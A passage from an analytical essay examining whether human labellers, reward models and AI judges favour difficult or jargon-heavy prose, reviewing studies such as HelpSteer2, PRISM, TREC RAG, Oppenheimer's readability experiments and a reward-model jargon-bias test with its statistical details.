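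An average complexity score for a dataset therefore describes mostly what users asked. The split also makes it possible to work out roughly what happens within a prompt, which is the comparison that a preference label records. If $s_C$ and $s_H$ are the between-prompt shares for complexity and helpfulness, the overall correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{s_C s_H}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-s_C)(1-s_H)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

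In HelpSteer2 the first square root is 0.11, because prompts hardly differ in how helpful their answers are. The second is 0.59. If prompts with more complex answers don't have more or less helpful answers on average, $r_{\text{between}}$ is zero, and the within-prompt correlation must be about 0.30 to produce the overall 0.18. In that case, combining prompts on different subjects weakens the measured link between complexity and helpfulness instead of creating it. If the ratings followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.30 would make the more complex of two answers the more helpful one in about 60% of pairs, which is close to the figure for MT-Bench.

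By contrast, differences between prompts could account for the whole correlation of 0.24 in the older dataset, HelpSteer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the between-prompt shares there at 68% for complexity and 24% for helpfulness, which makes the first square root 0.40. A between-prompt correlation of 0.58 would then produce the 0.24 even if raters had no tendency to rate the more complex answer to a given prompt higher. This might happen if, for example, the model did well on certain technical tasks and badly on certain simple ones. So the drop from 0.24 to 0.18 doesn't show that raters came to care less about complexity when comparing two answers, and they may even have come to care more.

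Length is a poor explanation for the HelpSteer2 result. Answer length had a correlation of only 0.08 with helpfulness, and the between-prompt share for verbosity was close to zero, so the pooled figure can't be masking a strong link within prompts. Correctness is a much better candidate. The two answers to each prompt always came from different sources, and NVIDIA's own models among them ranged from 8 billion to 340 billion parameters. Larger models probably gave answers that were more often correct and also sounded more expert. A rater who cared only about correctness would then have favoured more complex answers without meaning to.

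The complexity ratings are also not very reliable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate the reliability of one rater's score at 0.31 for complexity and 0.62 for helpfulness, on a scale where 1 would mean raters always agreed. Random disagreement makes a correlation look weaker than it is. But the same people gave both scores, and someone who finds an answer helpful may then credit it with more expertise, which would make the correlation look stronger. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

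### Comparing answers to the same prompt

A better approach is to compare only answers to the same prompt, control for which model wrote each one, and estimate the effects of several features together. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) did this with PRISM, the dataset that includes the question about South Africa's president. In late 2023, 1,396 people from many countries each held about six conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. This gave 29,347 rated answers from 21 models. Participants drew strong distinctions between answers, with a typical gap of 52 points between their highest and lowest ratings in a conversation.

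The statistical model has the form

$$\text{rating} = \alpha_{\text{conversation}} + \mu_{\text{model}} + \pi_{\text{position}} + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \text{error}$$

The first term absorbs whatever the answers in a conversation have in common, including the subject and how generous the rater is. The second absorbs the general quality of the model that wrote the answer, and the third absorbs the effect of the order in which the answers appeared on the screen. Each $x_k$ is a feature of the text, and its weight $\beta_k$ is the change in rating points associated with an increase of one standard deviation in that feature, if the other features stay the same.

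Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points. Relevance to the prompt came next at 3.69, followed by lists and headings at 1.93 and coherence at 1.58. Refusals and disclaimers such as "as an AI language model" lowered an answer's score by 2.14 points.

Chen and colleagues had planned to include readability in this list, using Flesch Reading Ease to represent how well written an answer was. Before looking at any ratings, they found that 12.9% of the answers stopped mid-sentence because of a length limit, while others contained repetition or an invented next message from the user. They judged these defects a better measure of poor writing and moved Reading Ease to an alternative version of the analysis. For that version, they report only combined results for seven features, which show whether people gave more weight to the features that matched their stated priorities. They don't report the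 weight people gave to readability itself, so the study doesn't show whether people rated harder-to-read answers higher.

Two of the features they did report are loosely related to dense prose. The first is the number of numerals and capitalised names per 100 words, a crude measure of how specific an answer is. Its weight was −0.51, so answers with more specifics scored very slightly lower than others of the same length. The second is variety of vocabulary, measured in a way that depends less on length than the simple ratio Hauptvogel and colleagues used. Its weight was −0.07, which is practically zero. Neither weight suggests that the participants rewarded density, but an answer can be full of names and dates and still be easy to read.

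The weight for length, 5.56, shows how large the confounding could be. Suppose that raters are indifferent to difficulty, and that answers one standard deviation harder to read are also 0.3 standard deviations longer. In an analysis that left out length, difficulty would appear to add 0.3 × 5.56, or about 1.7 points. That is nearly as large as the effect of lists and headings in the real data, but all of it would come from length. If a study reports a preference for harder text without controlling for length, some or all of that preference may be for longer text.

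A preference for length isn't necessarily a bias, either. The median answer in PRISM was only 57 words. Chen and colleagues searched the participants' written comments and found that 24% of them had asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, while 7% had asked for a shorter one. People who asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight in their ratings, even in later conversations. Many participants may have wanted more information than they got. Today's chatbots often write several hundred words, and a preference for length among short answers may not carry over to long ones.

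Some of the length effect also depends on which answers people compare. After the opening message, participants chose between two answers from the same model, and the weight for length was 1.84 points, about a third of its value when the answers came from different models. Length also mattered more for longer prompts and for controversial topics, so a single correction for length can be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

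### A case where the easier answer won

The datasets discussed so far contain answers from 2024 or earlier, most of them far simpler than the dense reports current models can write. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent comparison. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems. In this part of TREC, systems searched a huge collection of web pages and wrote cited reports of up to 1,024 words. Human assessors compared two of the team's systems, one built on the open-weight model GLM-5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

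The reports from the GLM-5 system were much easier to read. Their average Flesch-Kincaid grade was 15.7, against 22.2 for the GPT-5.6-Sol system, and they were easier on all 17 topics in the first batch. Zendel and colleagues removed citations, reference lists and formatting marks before calculating the grades, so those can't explain the gap. Sentence length accounts for about 5 of the 6.5 grades between them, since sentences averaged 21.8 words in the GLM-5 reports and 34.9 in the GPT-5.6-Sol reports.

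The assessors preferred the reports that were easier to read on 13 of the 17 topics, although those reports were shorter, cited fewer sources and covered less of what a good report was supposed to contain. On a topic about school safety, the GLM-5 report covered a third of the required points and the GPT-5.6-Sol report covered five sixths. The GLM-5 report won 13 of its 14 comparisons with other reports, while the GPT-5.6-Sol report won 6, lost 6 and tied 2.

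This is the opposite of what the claim predicts, but it doesn't show that the assessors chose the GLM-5 reports because they were easier to read. If they had, GLM-5's lead should have been largest on the topics where the readability gap was widest. Zendel and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.27 between the two, which could easily be chance (p = 0.30). But with 17 topics, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of readability. The difference in length didn't predict GLM-5's lead either. Because the GLM-5 reports were easier to read on every topic, the comparison can't separate readability from other consistent differences between the two systems, such as structure, tone or how they handled uncertainty.

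In a second batch of 25 topics, the assessors instead tended to give the harder-to-read reports the higher overall rating. This time they had to list facts that a good report should contain before they compared any reports. That may have shifted their attention from the writing to coverage, where the GPT-5.6-Sol system was stronger. If so, labellers' instructions could determine whether they prefer the harder text. But the difference in the second batch could also be due to chance (p = 0.11), and the topics had changed along with the instructions.

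## Why a reader may take difficult prose for expert prose

To test whether difficulty itself affects readers' choices, experimenters make a text harder or easier to read and see how their judgements change. Psychologists have two theories about this, which lead to opposite predictions.

On the signalling account, readers treat difficult prose as a sign that the writer knows the subject. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) gives several reasons why they might. People with large vocabularies do tend to be more intelligent. Readers also assume that a writer has put things as plainly as the subject allows, so they may attribute the difficulty of a text to its ideas. And someone who has struggled through a page may prefer to think the effort was worthwhile. Students seem to count on this effect, since 86% of the 110 Stanford undergraduates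 Oppenheimer polled admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

A reader who reasons this way isn't necessarily making a mistake. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{expert} \mid \text{difficult})}{P(\text{novice} \mid \text{difficult})} = \frac{P(\text{expert})}{P(\text{novice})} \times \frac{P(\text{difficult} \mid \text{expert})}{P(\text{difficult} \mid \text{novice})}$$

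Suppose that 60% of experts write difficult prose about their subject and only 20% of novices do (these numbers are invented). Experts are then three times as likely as novices to write difficult prose, so difficult prose triples the odds that the writer is an expert. A reader who can't check the content would be right to take that into account.

Psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe and like text that feels easy to take in. This ease is called processing fluency, and it would lead readers to prefer easy prose. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* reports an experiment with 650 people in which jargon made science texts harder to read fluently even when the texts defined the terms.

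Both accounts could be true of the same reader, who may find an answer tiresome and still be impressed by it. If so, an experiment measures only which effect is larger for the readers and text it used.

### Answers written as if by an expert

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the style of chatbot answers. They asked five models, including Llama 2 and Falcon, for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, and added an instruction about style to the requests. One instruction was to use short words and simple language, as if talking to a child. Another was to use complex language, long words and technical terms, "as if you are an expert". Two more made the model sound unsure or authoritative.

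Annotators who didn't see these instructions judged 1,500 answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, another looked for specific errors, and a third rated how complex and how assertive each answer was. Quality scores correlated with both complexity (0.53) and assertiveness (0.68).

The comparison between instructions supports the signalling account less strongly than the 0.53 correlation seems to, because asking for complex language raised the average quality score only slightly. Part of the correlation may come from the answers written to sound unsure. Those got the lowest quality scores, and about a quarter of them were refusals. Annotators also tended to rate unassertive answers as less complex.

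If annotators took complex language for expertise, they should also have trusted the facts more. Hosking and colleagues could test this because they checked some of the answers themselves:

| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to annotators | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
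| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The annotators' estimates of the error rate hardly changed with the complexity of the answers. An authoritative tone did mislead them. They reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers and the most in the unsure ones, although the researchers found about twice as many errors in the authoritative answers. So annotators trusted confident writers more, but there is no sign that long words had the same effect. The test was not very sensitive, though, because the annotators reported less than a quarter of the researchers' error rate in every group except the unsure answers. They were also told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, which someone choosing the better of two answers might not bother to do.

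Hosking and colleagues found fewer errors in the complex answers than in the simple ones, but they checked only about 60 of each. Their percentages are consistent with 11 faulty answers out of 59 for complex language and 15 out of 60 for simple language, a difference that could easily be chance. A real difference would make complexity a useful sign of accuracy, though the instruction to act as an expert may have reduced the errors, rather than the vocabulary that came with it.

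Complex wording may have hidden repetition from the annotators, because a repeated point is easier to miss when both versions are hard to read. The researchers judged 15.2% of the complex answers to be repetitive, compared with 1.7% of the simple ones, but annotators noticed repetition in only 3.2% of the complex answers.

These results don't explain why complexity and quality were correlated. The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as the wording, and an adult who wants to know how to make sloe gin may not enjoy an answer written for a child. Annotators also preferred longer answers, until they became repetitive, and the correlation doesn't control for length. It's also possible that people see an answer as more sophisticated because it is good. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to change the wording and keep the content the same.

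### Long words that add nothing

In the first of several experiments, Oppenheimer took excerpts from six personal statements by applicants to graduate programmes in English literature and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. In a milder version, he replaced every third one. Each of 71 students read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were. He combined the two answers into a score from −7 to 7, which averaged 0.67 for the originals, −0.17 for the milder versions and −2.1 for the full versions.

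A word from a thesaurus is often worse as well as longer, so the students may just have been marking down bad writing. Oppenheimer's next experiment used two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes, one more complex than the other. Students who knew Descartes was the author rated his intelligence at 6.5 out of 7 after reading the simpler translation and 5.6 after the complex one. Students who didn't know rated the author's intelligence at 4.7 and 4.0. But the translator who wrote the simpler version may also have been the better writer.

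The third experiment deals with both objections. From 25 sociology dissertation abstracts, Oppenheimer picked the one with the highest proportion of long words and replaced its words of nine or more letters with shorter synonyms, again from the thesaurus. Students who read the simplified version rated its author slightly more intelligent than those who read the original did, at 4.80 against 4.26. If mechanical replacement spoiled a text, the simplified version should have done worse.

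The statistics are weaker than the paper's wording suggests. The test result for the admissions essays gives a p-value of about 0.09, not below 0.05 as printed, although a simple correlation between complexity and rating does have a p-value below 0.05. An ordinary two-sided test gives about 0.06 for the translations and 0.05 for the dissertation. All three effects are in the same direction, so the results are more convincing together than separately, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

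To check whether ease of reading was responsible, Oppenheimer kept the words the same and changed how they looked. Students who read an essay in a hard-to-read italic font rated its author a little less intelligent, at 4.04 compared with 4.50, though this too could be chance. A last experiment gave the opposite result. Oppenheimer printed an essay when the department's printer was low on toner, so the text was faint and streaky. Students who read that copy rated the author at 5.0, compared with 4.0 from those who read a clean copy.

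His explanation is that the students could see the printer was to blame and overcorrected for it. If that is right, the effect of difficulty depends on what readers blame for it. Someone who finds an answer about tax law hard to read may blame tax law and think no less of the writer, or even somewhat more. Only 27 students took part in the toner experiment, so this is more a useful idea than an established result.

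Oppenheimer also limits his conclusion to needless complexity. Stanford students could understand the content despite the long words and see that the words added nothing. His conclusion may not apply to readers who can't do that.

### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) studied those readers in nine experiments with 6,698 participants. The experiments show both effects in the same people and explain well when each appears.

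The explanations concerned little-known facts, such as that some candy gives off sparks when crushed. In the first experiment, they were circular and only restated the fact. The plain version was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A jargon version of about the same length was "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". A third version added jargon to the plain text, which made it longer. Other participants read minimal explanations, which gave part of the mechanism, or complete ones, which went through each step from cause to effect.

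People rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how satisfying and how comprehensible it was. The table shows how the ratings for the version with jargon differed from those for the plain version. The differences in brackets could be due to chance.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
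|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | (−0.10) | −0.48 |
| Minimal | (−0.02) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | (−0.08) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

When jargon replaced plain words in a circular explanation, people understood it less but liked it more. The two versions were about equally long, so length can't account for this. When the explanation had real content, the same change made people like it less, as the fluency account predicts.

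Cruz and Lombrozo think that people notice the gap in a circular explanation when it is written in plain words, but assume that unfamiliar jargon fills the gap. In a further experiment, participants did report fewer gaps in circular explanations with jargon. People still rated circular explanations with made-up terms such as "dryholysis" about 0.4 points more satisfying than plain ones, so they can't have been responding to anything they learned from the words.

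Jargon made people think the source had more expertise whether the explanation was circular or complete, but it raised their satisfaction only with the circular ones. This limits the signalling account, because taking jargon as a sign of expertise didn't make people like a complete explanation more.

If labellers behave the same way, jargon will mainly help poor answers. For example, adding "vasodilatory modulation" might greatly help an answer that only says a drug lowers blood pressure, but it would not help one that explains how the drug does so. A large dataset could therefore show only a weak average preference for difficult prose, even if the effect on poor answers is strong.

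These experiments are still only indirect evidence about preference labels, because participants rated single explanations of a few sentences instead of choosing between two answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues had people choose between answers with and without added jargon, which is much closer to labelling. Cruz and Lombrozo raise the possibility that language models could learn what readers find satisfying and use jargon by default.

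### What decides which effect is stronger

A rater who can judge the content has less need of clues about the writer, so jargon should do less to hide a poor answer. But an expert also reads the field's jargon easily, so it counts less against the answer. Oppenheimer adds that experts may take plain wording as a sign that the writer is an outsider. An expert rater could therefore prefer the technical version of a good answer even though a beginner would prefer the plain one.

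Professional writers may also respond to plain prose differently from their readers. In *Reading dies in complexity*, Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024) analysed over 30,000 field experiments in which *The Washington Post* and the website Upworthy tested different headlines, and found that readers preferred the simpler ones. In a follow-up experiment, members of the public paid more attention to simple headlines than to complex ones, but professional writers, including journalists, didn't show this pattern. A company that hires skilled writers to label answers may therefore get labels that favour plain prose less than its users would.

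The result for headlines was not obvious in advance. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, the plan for another study of headline experiments, predicted that easier headlines would do worse, partly because earlier research had linked literary success with lower readability. Its pilot data showed no significant effect.

Jargon can also lose some of its appeal once a rater has to use the text. Cruz and Lombrozo had participants rate an explanation, try to answer a follow-up question about it, and then rate it again. For circular explanations, the advantage of jargon fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55. In a second experiment, participants wrote their own explanation of the phenomenon between ratings, and the advantage fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5. Trying to use the jargon-filled explanations showed people that they had learned very little from them. Ratings of the plain circular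 explanations didn't fall, and in the second experiment they rose slightly.

Participants who read jargon also expected to explain the phenomenon better themselves. Only 22% of a sample of the explanations they then wrote contained any jargon. Cruz and Lombrozo had 421 new people rate these explanations, and the ones with jargon scored 0.92 points higher than explanations by people who had read only the plain version. When people who had read jargon left it out of their explanations, their ratings were not clearly higher than those of the plain-version group. The people who reproduced the terms may have understood more, or jargon may impress readers even when a layperson has copied it.

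Labellers seldom have to use the answers they judge. Hosking and colleagues told their annotators to imagine that they had sent the request and to say how happy they would be with each response. Someone who only imagines fixing a boiler has no reason to notice that "recalibrate the pressure differential" leaves out which valve to turn, but someone trying to fix one will notice on reaching that step. The headline readers could also ignore anything that looked like hard work. Labellers who are paid to compare two answers can't entirely skip the hard one, so part of the natural penalty for difficult prose is missing.

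In three studies, McCarthy and Keil (2020, *Jargon Jinx*) found that children had intuitions about who was an expert and who was understandable, but failed to combine them sensibly when judging who was a good teacher. Adults know that a teacher needs both knowledge and clarity, but a labeller faces a similar problem whenever the answer that sounds more expert is also less clear.

How closely a labeller reads is the hardest of these conditions to observe. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked reading with a computer mouse, as a cheap substitute for an eye tracker. They blurred the text so that annotators had to move the cursor over the words to read them. They recruited 300 people to label 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, with three people judging each pair. HH-RLHF is the crowdworker dataset in which Hauptvogel and colleagues found a slight preference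 for harder-to-read answers.

On average, the annotators looked at only 55% of the words in the two answers for long enough to read them. This exaggerates how much they missed, because readers normally pass quickly over words like "the". But the words they skipped came mostly towards the end of an answer, and they skipped about 40% more in the answers they rejected than in the ones they chose. De Langis and colleagues conclude that annotators often make up their minds partway through. The answers averaged only about 140 words, and people may well skip more of the much longer ones that current chatbots write.

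A skimmer might be more impressed by jargon than a careful reader, because technical words stand out at a glance, while noticing that an explanation is circular requires following it. But a skimmer might also give up on a dense paragraph, as the headline readers did. De Langis and colleagues didn't compare hard answers with easy ones, so their data can't settle which is more likely. They did find that many labels rest on a partial reading, so first impressions of the prose have more chance to affect them.

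The annotators also reread the answer they chose more often (38% of cases) than the one they rejected (25%), and those who reread anything usually finished with the answer they chose. Someone who returns to a favourite is more likely to be confirming a choice than testing it, although rereading might expose an empty explanation. The annotators had to move a mouse to see each word, which is an unnatural way to read, and they may be either more careful or less careful when reading normally.

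### When difficult prose costs nothing

The signalling account works only if difficult prose is harder for novices to write than for experts. A language model removes that obstacle. In the invented example, if AI lets novices write difficult prose as often as experts do, the last fraction in the formula falls from 3 to 1, and a reader can no longer use difficulty to tell experts from novices. If the people with the least to say rely on AI most, the fraction drops below 1 and difficult prose becomes evidence against expertise.

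Something like this may have happened in science. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a text detector to sort preprints (papers posted before a journal has accepted them) by whether they showed signs of AI assistance. They measured complexity by reversing the sign of the Flesch Reading Ease score, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough measure of quality. The comparison covered about a quarter of a million manuscripts from 2023 and 2024.

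AI-assisted manuscripts were harder to read on average. Harder manuscripts were more likely to get published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. They also found it when they measured complexity only by syllables per word.

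Neither half of this result shows that reviewers were reacting to the prose. Researchers with stronger results may have more complicated things to report. The reversal needs a separate explanation, because if AI had only made complexity uninformative, the link with publication would have disappeared instead of changing direction. Complexity in AI-assisted papers may reflect how much of the writing the researchers left to the model, and those with weaker papers may have left more of it. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have identified a cause, and their detector probably misses authors who edit AI text heavily.

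*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the editors of the management journal *Organization Science*, supports part of that explanation. It examined 6,957 first submissions to the journal. The reading ease of the abstracts barely changed between 2013 and the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. By January 2026 it was 1.28 standard deviations lower than in January 2021, and heavily AI-written submissions accounted for nearly all of the decline. For comparison, the gaps Hauptvogel and colleagues measured between chosen and rejected answers were less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

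Abstracts with more AI writing also used more jargon and turned more verbs into nouns, as in "operationalization". On some other measures they looked better, with fewer passives, less hedging and more specific details. The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's launch. The AI score is a commercial detector's estimate of how much of the abstract AI wrote.

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Reading ease, in standard deviations from the mean | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
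|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | +0.04 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | −0.33 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | −0.61 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | −1.27 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

These editors clearly didn't favour difficult prose, but they may not have minded it much either. When Gartenberg and colleagues analysed reading ease and AI score together, abstracts that were one standard deviation easier to read were only 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to be rejected without review. At the same level of reading ease, going from no AI writing to all AI writing raised the chance of such a rejection by 19 to 30 points. The editors were probably reacting mostly to the research.

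When papers by the same author are compared, the AI score is no longer significantly linked to the decision, but easier writing still goes with fewer rejections. This suggests that the AI score partly reflects which authors were submitting weaker papers. The result for easier writing conflicts with the finding of Kusumegi and colleagues that harder-to-read human-written papers did better. The two studies cover different fields and outcomes, so readers in some disciplines may reward plain writing more than readers in others.

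Difficult prose should impress people least when, like journal editors, they know the subject and are accountable for their decisions. Many labellers lack both the knowledge and the accountability. A model can also write in a difficult style as easily as in a plain one, so if both answers come from the same model, the harder one is no evidence of greater knowledge. If they come from a weak model and a strong one, difficulty may still be a clue to which model wrote which. A labeller usually can't tell which case applies, and anyone who has learned from human writers to associate difficulty with expertise will reward the harder answer in both.

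## Whether reward models and AI judges learn to favour difficulty

When Bharadwaj and colleagues gave four reward models plain and jargon-filled versions of the same answers, the jargon-filled version scored higher about half the time. People who compared the same pairs mostly chose the plain version. On this evidence, reward models don't favour jargon, but their scores reflect little of people's dislike of it.

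### One answer, rewritten twice

The test used 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each question was a single grammatical sentence in English. OpenAI's GPT-4o then did three things for each one:

1. It answered the question, with the instruction to be as helpful as possible.
2. It rewrote that answer using "domain-specific terminology and advanced jargon" to suit a technically proficient audience. This is the jargon version.
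3. It rewrote the jargon version, replacing the technical terms with simple, common words that a non-expert could understand. This is the plain version.

The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer. A language model that rewrites a text usually changes other things too, such as the opening or the rhythm of the sentences. If the jargon version had been compared with the original, a reward model could have responded to those changes. Because both versions are rewrites, such changes should largely cancel out.

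Three people from the recruitment site Prolific judged each pair and gave a short reason for their choice. The majority decided the result. After dropping ties and fully split votes, Bharadwaj and colleagues had 91 jargon pairs.

They then calculated two rates:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the reward model scored the jargon version of pair $i$ higher, and 0 otherwise. $h_i$ is 1 if most of the people chose the jargon version, and 0 otherwise. The skew rate is how often the model scored the jargon version higher, and the miscalibration rate is how often its choice differed from the majority's.

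A model can have a moderate skew rate and still disagree with people often. Suppose people choose jargon in two pairs out of ten and a model does so in five. If the model's five include the people's two, they disagree on three pairs, and miscalibration is 30%. If the model's five include neither, they disagree on seven, and miscalibration is 70%.

### What people and reward models chose

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection, which contains 80,000 preference labels. The table compares how often jargon was preferred in those labels and in the test.

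| Source of the choice | Answers compared | Jargon version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork labels | Training pairs in which only one answer had jargon | 54.4% |
| People, by majority | Rewritten pairs | 20.9% |
| Reward models, on average | The same rewritten pairs | 47.5% |

People preferred the jargon version in 19 of the 91 pairs. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 14% to 30%, but even 30% is far below half. This is good evidence that difficult wording doesn't itself attract people, at least when the question is an everyday one and the answer has real content. It fits the experiments by Cruz and Lombrozo, in which jargon made only empty explanations more satisfying.

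The majority vote makes the dislike of jargon look stronger than it was among individual judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 77.3%, counting a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as 2/3, which works out at 29 unanimous pairs and 62 split ones. If every dissenter chose the other version, between 30% and 44% of individual votes went to jargon. Many training labels record one person's choice, so labels from these people would favour plain wording less strongly than the majority-vote figure of 20.9% suggests.

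The reward models' 47.5% is an average over four models, ranging from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, which may have differed from each other. That average is too close to half to show a preference in either direction. The 27-point gap between the models and the people is much too large to be chance.

The paper's abstract reports a preference for the altered answer in over 60% of cases and a miscalibration rate of about 40%. Both figures are averages over five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), so neither measures a preference for difficulty alone. The skew rate for lists was 89.5%, which raises the average considerably.

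Miscalibration for jargon was above 50%, one of the two highest rates among the five features. A coin toss would disagree with people half the time, so the scores did not help predict which version people would prefer. Besides scoring jargon too highly, the models must have scored the plain version higher in more than half of the 19 pairs where people preferred jargon, because the two skew rates could not otherwise produce disagreement above 50%. With so few pairs, this could be an accident of the sample.

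### How a slight imbalance could mislead a reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the bias began in the training data. They had GPT-4o check 2,500 Skywork pairs for jargon. It found jargon in both answers in 28.9% of pairs, in neither in 40.2%, in only the chosen answer in 16.8%, and in only the rejected answer in 14.1%. When only one answer had jargon, that answer was therefore the chosen one 54.4% of the time.

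As in the bread example, harder answers can win more often even if labellers dislike their wording. Suppose that labellers choose the more accurate of two answers, except that when it contains jargon, they reject it one time in ten because of the jargon. If the answer with jargon is more accurate in 60% of pairs, it will win 54% of all pairs (0.6 × 0.9).

A reward model that could check accuracy would learn to reward it and slightly penalise jargon. Without that ability, the model would give jargon a small bonus, about 0.16 in reward if text with more jargon won 54% of comparisons. It would then score a technical version above a plain version with the same content, although the labellers would choose the plain one.

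This explains how a shortcut could form, but it predicts a much higher skew rate than the models showed. A bonus of 0.16 matters little when one answer is right and the other wrong, but it decides which answer scores higher when the two differ only in jargon. The skew rate counts which answer scored higher and ignores the margin, so a reward model with a uniform bonus for jargon should have a skew rate close to 100%. The average was 47.5%, so the four models can't all have learned such a bonus, unless the rewriting changed other things that mattered just as much.

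A more modest and more plausible explanation is that labellers of ordinary preference data seldom see the same content in both plain and technical words. They therefore rarely reject an answer purely for its jargon, so a reward model has little chance to learn that people do this.

For other features too, biases in the model do not simply follow imbalances in the data. In the Skywork sample, the longer answer was rejected in 51.6% of pairs and chosen in 44.6%. A model that copied this imbalance would favour shorter answers, but the reward models scored the lengthened version higher 60.1% of the time. The mismatch is even clearer for vagueness. In 45.8% of pairs only the rejected answer was vague, and in 2.1% only the chosen one was, yet the reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time. Reward models weigh many features together, so the imbalance in one feature does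 not reliably predict what they learn.

The 54.4% figure comes from about 770 sampled pairs that differed in jargon, which puts the true figure between roughly 51% and 58%. GPT-4o's instructions for finding jargon also labelled the two answers "chosen" and "rejected". If GPT-4o associates jargon with good or bad answers, these labels could have affected what it found.

The Skywork labels are only partly human preferences, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them that way. Skywork combines several public datasets. People rated the answers in one of them, HelpSteer2, but much of the rest is synthetic, and for many pairs an existing reward model picked the winner. The 54.4% therefore mixes the preferences of people and AI systems. The drop from 54.4% to 20.9% may partly reflect this difference in who chose, as well as the effect of isolating jargon from everything else.

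### Whether the rewriting changed more than jargon

The instructions for adding jargon were looser than those for adding length. For length, GPT-4o had to make the answer longer and "change *nothing* else". The jargon instructions had no such limit and named a different audience for each version. A writer who switches from addressing experts to addressing beginners will probably change the examples and the amount of background and detail, as well as the vocabulary.

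In the paper's example about exercise and blood pressure, the jargon version also adds information, namely that exercise affects weight by breaking down fat. A reader might prefer that version for the added explanation, despite the term "adipocyte lipolysis".

Asking for plain language can also make an answer much shorter. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that a Qwen model's answers fell from 436 words to 145 when it had to write for a general audience and avoid jargon, acronyms and complex sentences. Removing technical terms naturally loses some detail, but according to the paper, the drop is too large for that to be the only cause. The models in this study wrote new answers, while the jargon test used rewrites of existing ones, so the effect there may have been smaller.

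If the plain versions lost content, people chose them despite the loss, so they dislike jargon more than the figures show. The reward models might then have scored the jargon versions higher for their extra content, and would be less favourable to jargon itself than 47.5% suggests. But GPT-4o may instead have added helpful explanations when it simplified the answers, and people may have chosen the plain versions for those explanations.

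The two versions also differ in that GPT-4o rewrote the jargon version once and the plain version twice. If each rewrite smooths the prose a little or drops a detail, the plain version has been smoothed more or has lost more detail.

A better test would include several kinds of difficulty. The 91 pairs test jargon, but they don't deliberately vary sentence length, stacked nouns or missing connecting words. A reward model could be neutral towards jargon and still favour or penalise these other kinds of difficulty.

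### Teaching a reward model that jargon can lose

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them a little further on pairs in which only the rejected answer contained jargon. They made 750 of these pairs by taking Skywork pairs with no jargon in either answer and having GPT-4o add jargon to the rejected one. They also mixed in 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena so that the data wouldn't become too unusual.

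The skew rate for jargon fell by 25.8 points to 21.7%, close to the 20.9% for people. Miscalibration fell by 17.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 31 points, so the repair almost certainly helped, but by an uncertain amount. When the researchers applied the repair to jargon, length and vagueness together, with 500 new pairs for each, the skew rate for jargon fell to just over 23% and miscalibration fell by 15.1 points. The models' average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, dropped by only about 0.9%.

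The repaired models matched how often people chose jargon, but probably not when they chose it. Since miscalibration started just above 50%, it must have ended at about a third. Now imagine a model that picks the jargon version in 21.7% of pairs at random. It would disagree with people in

$$0.217 \times 0.791 + 0.783 \times 0.209 \approx 0.34$$

of pairs, which is about the same. A model that always chose the plain version would do better still, because it would be wrong only in the 20.9% of pairs where people preferred jargon.

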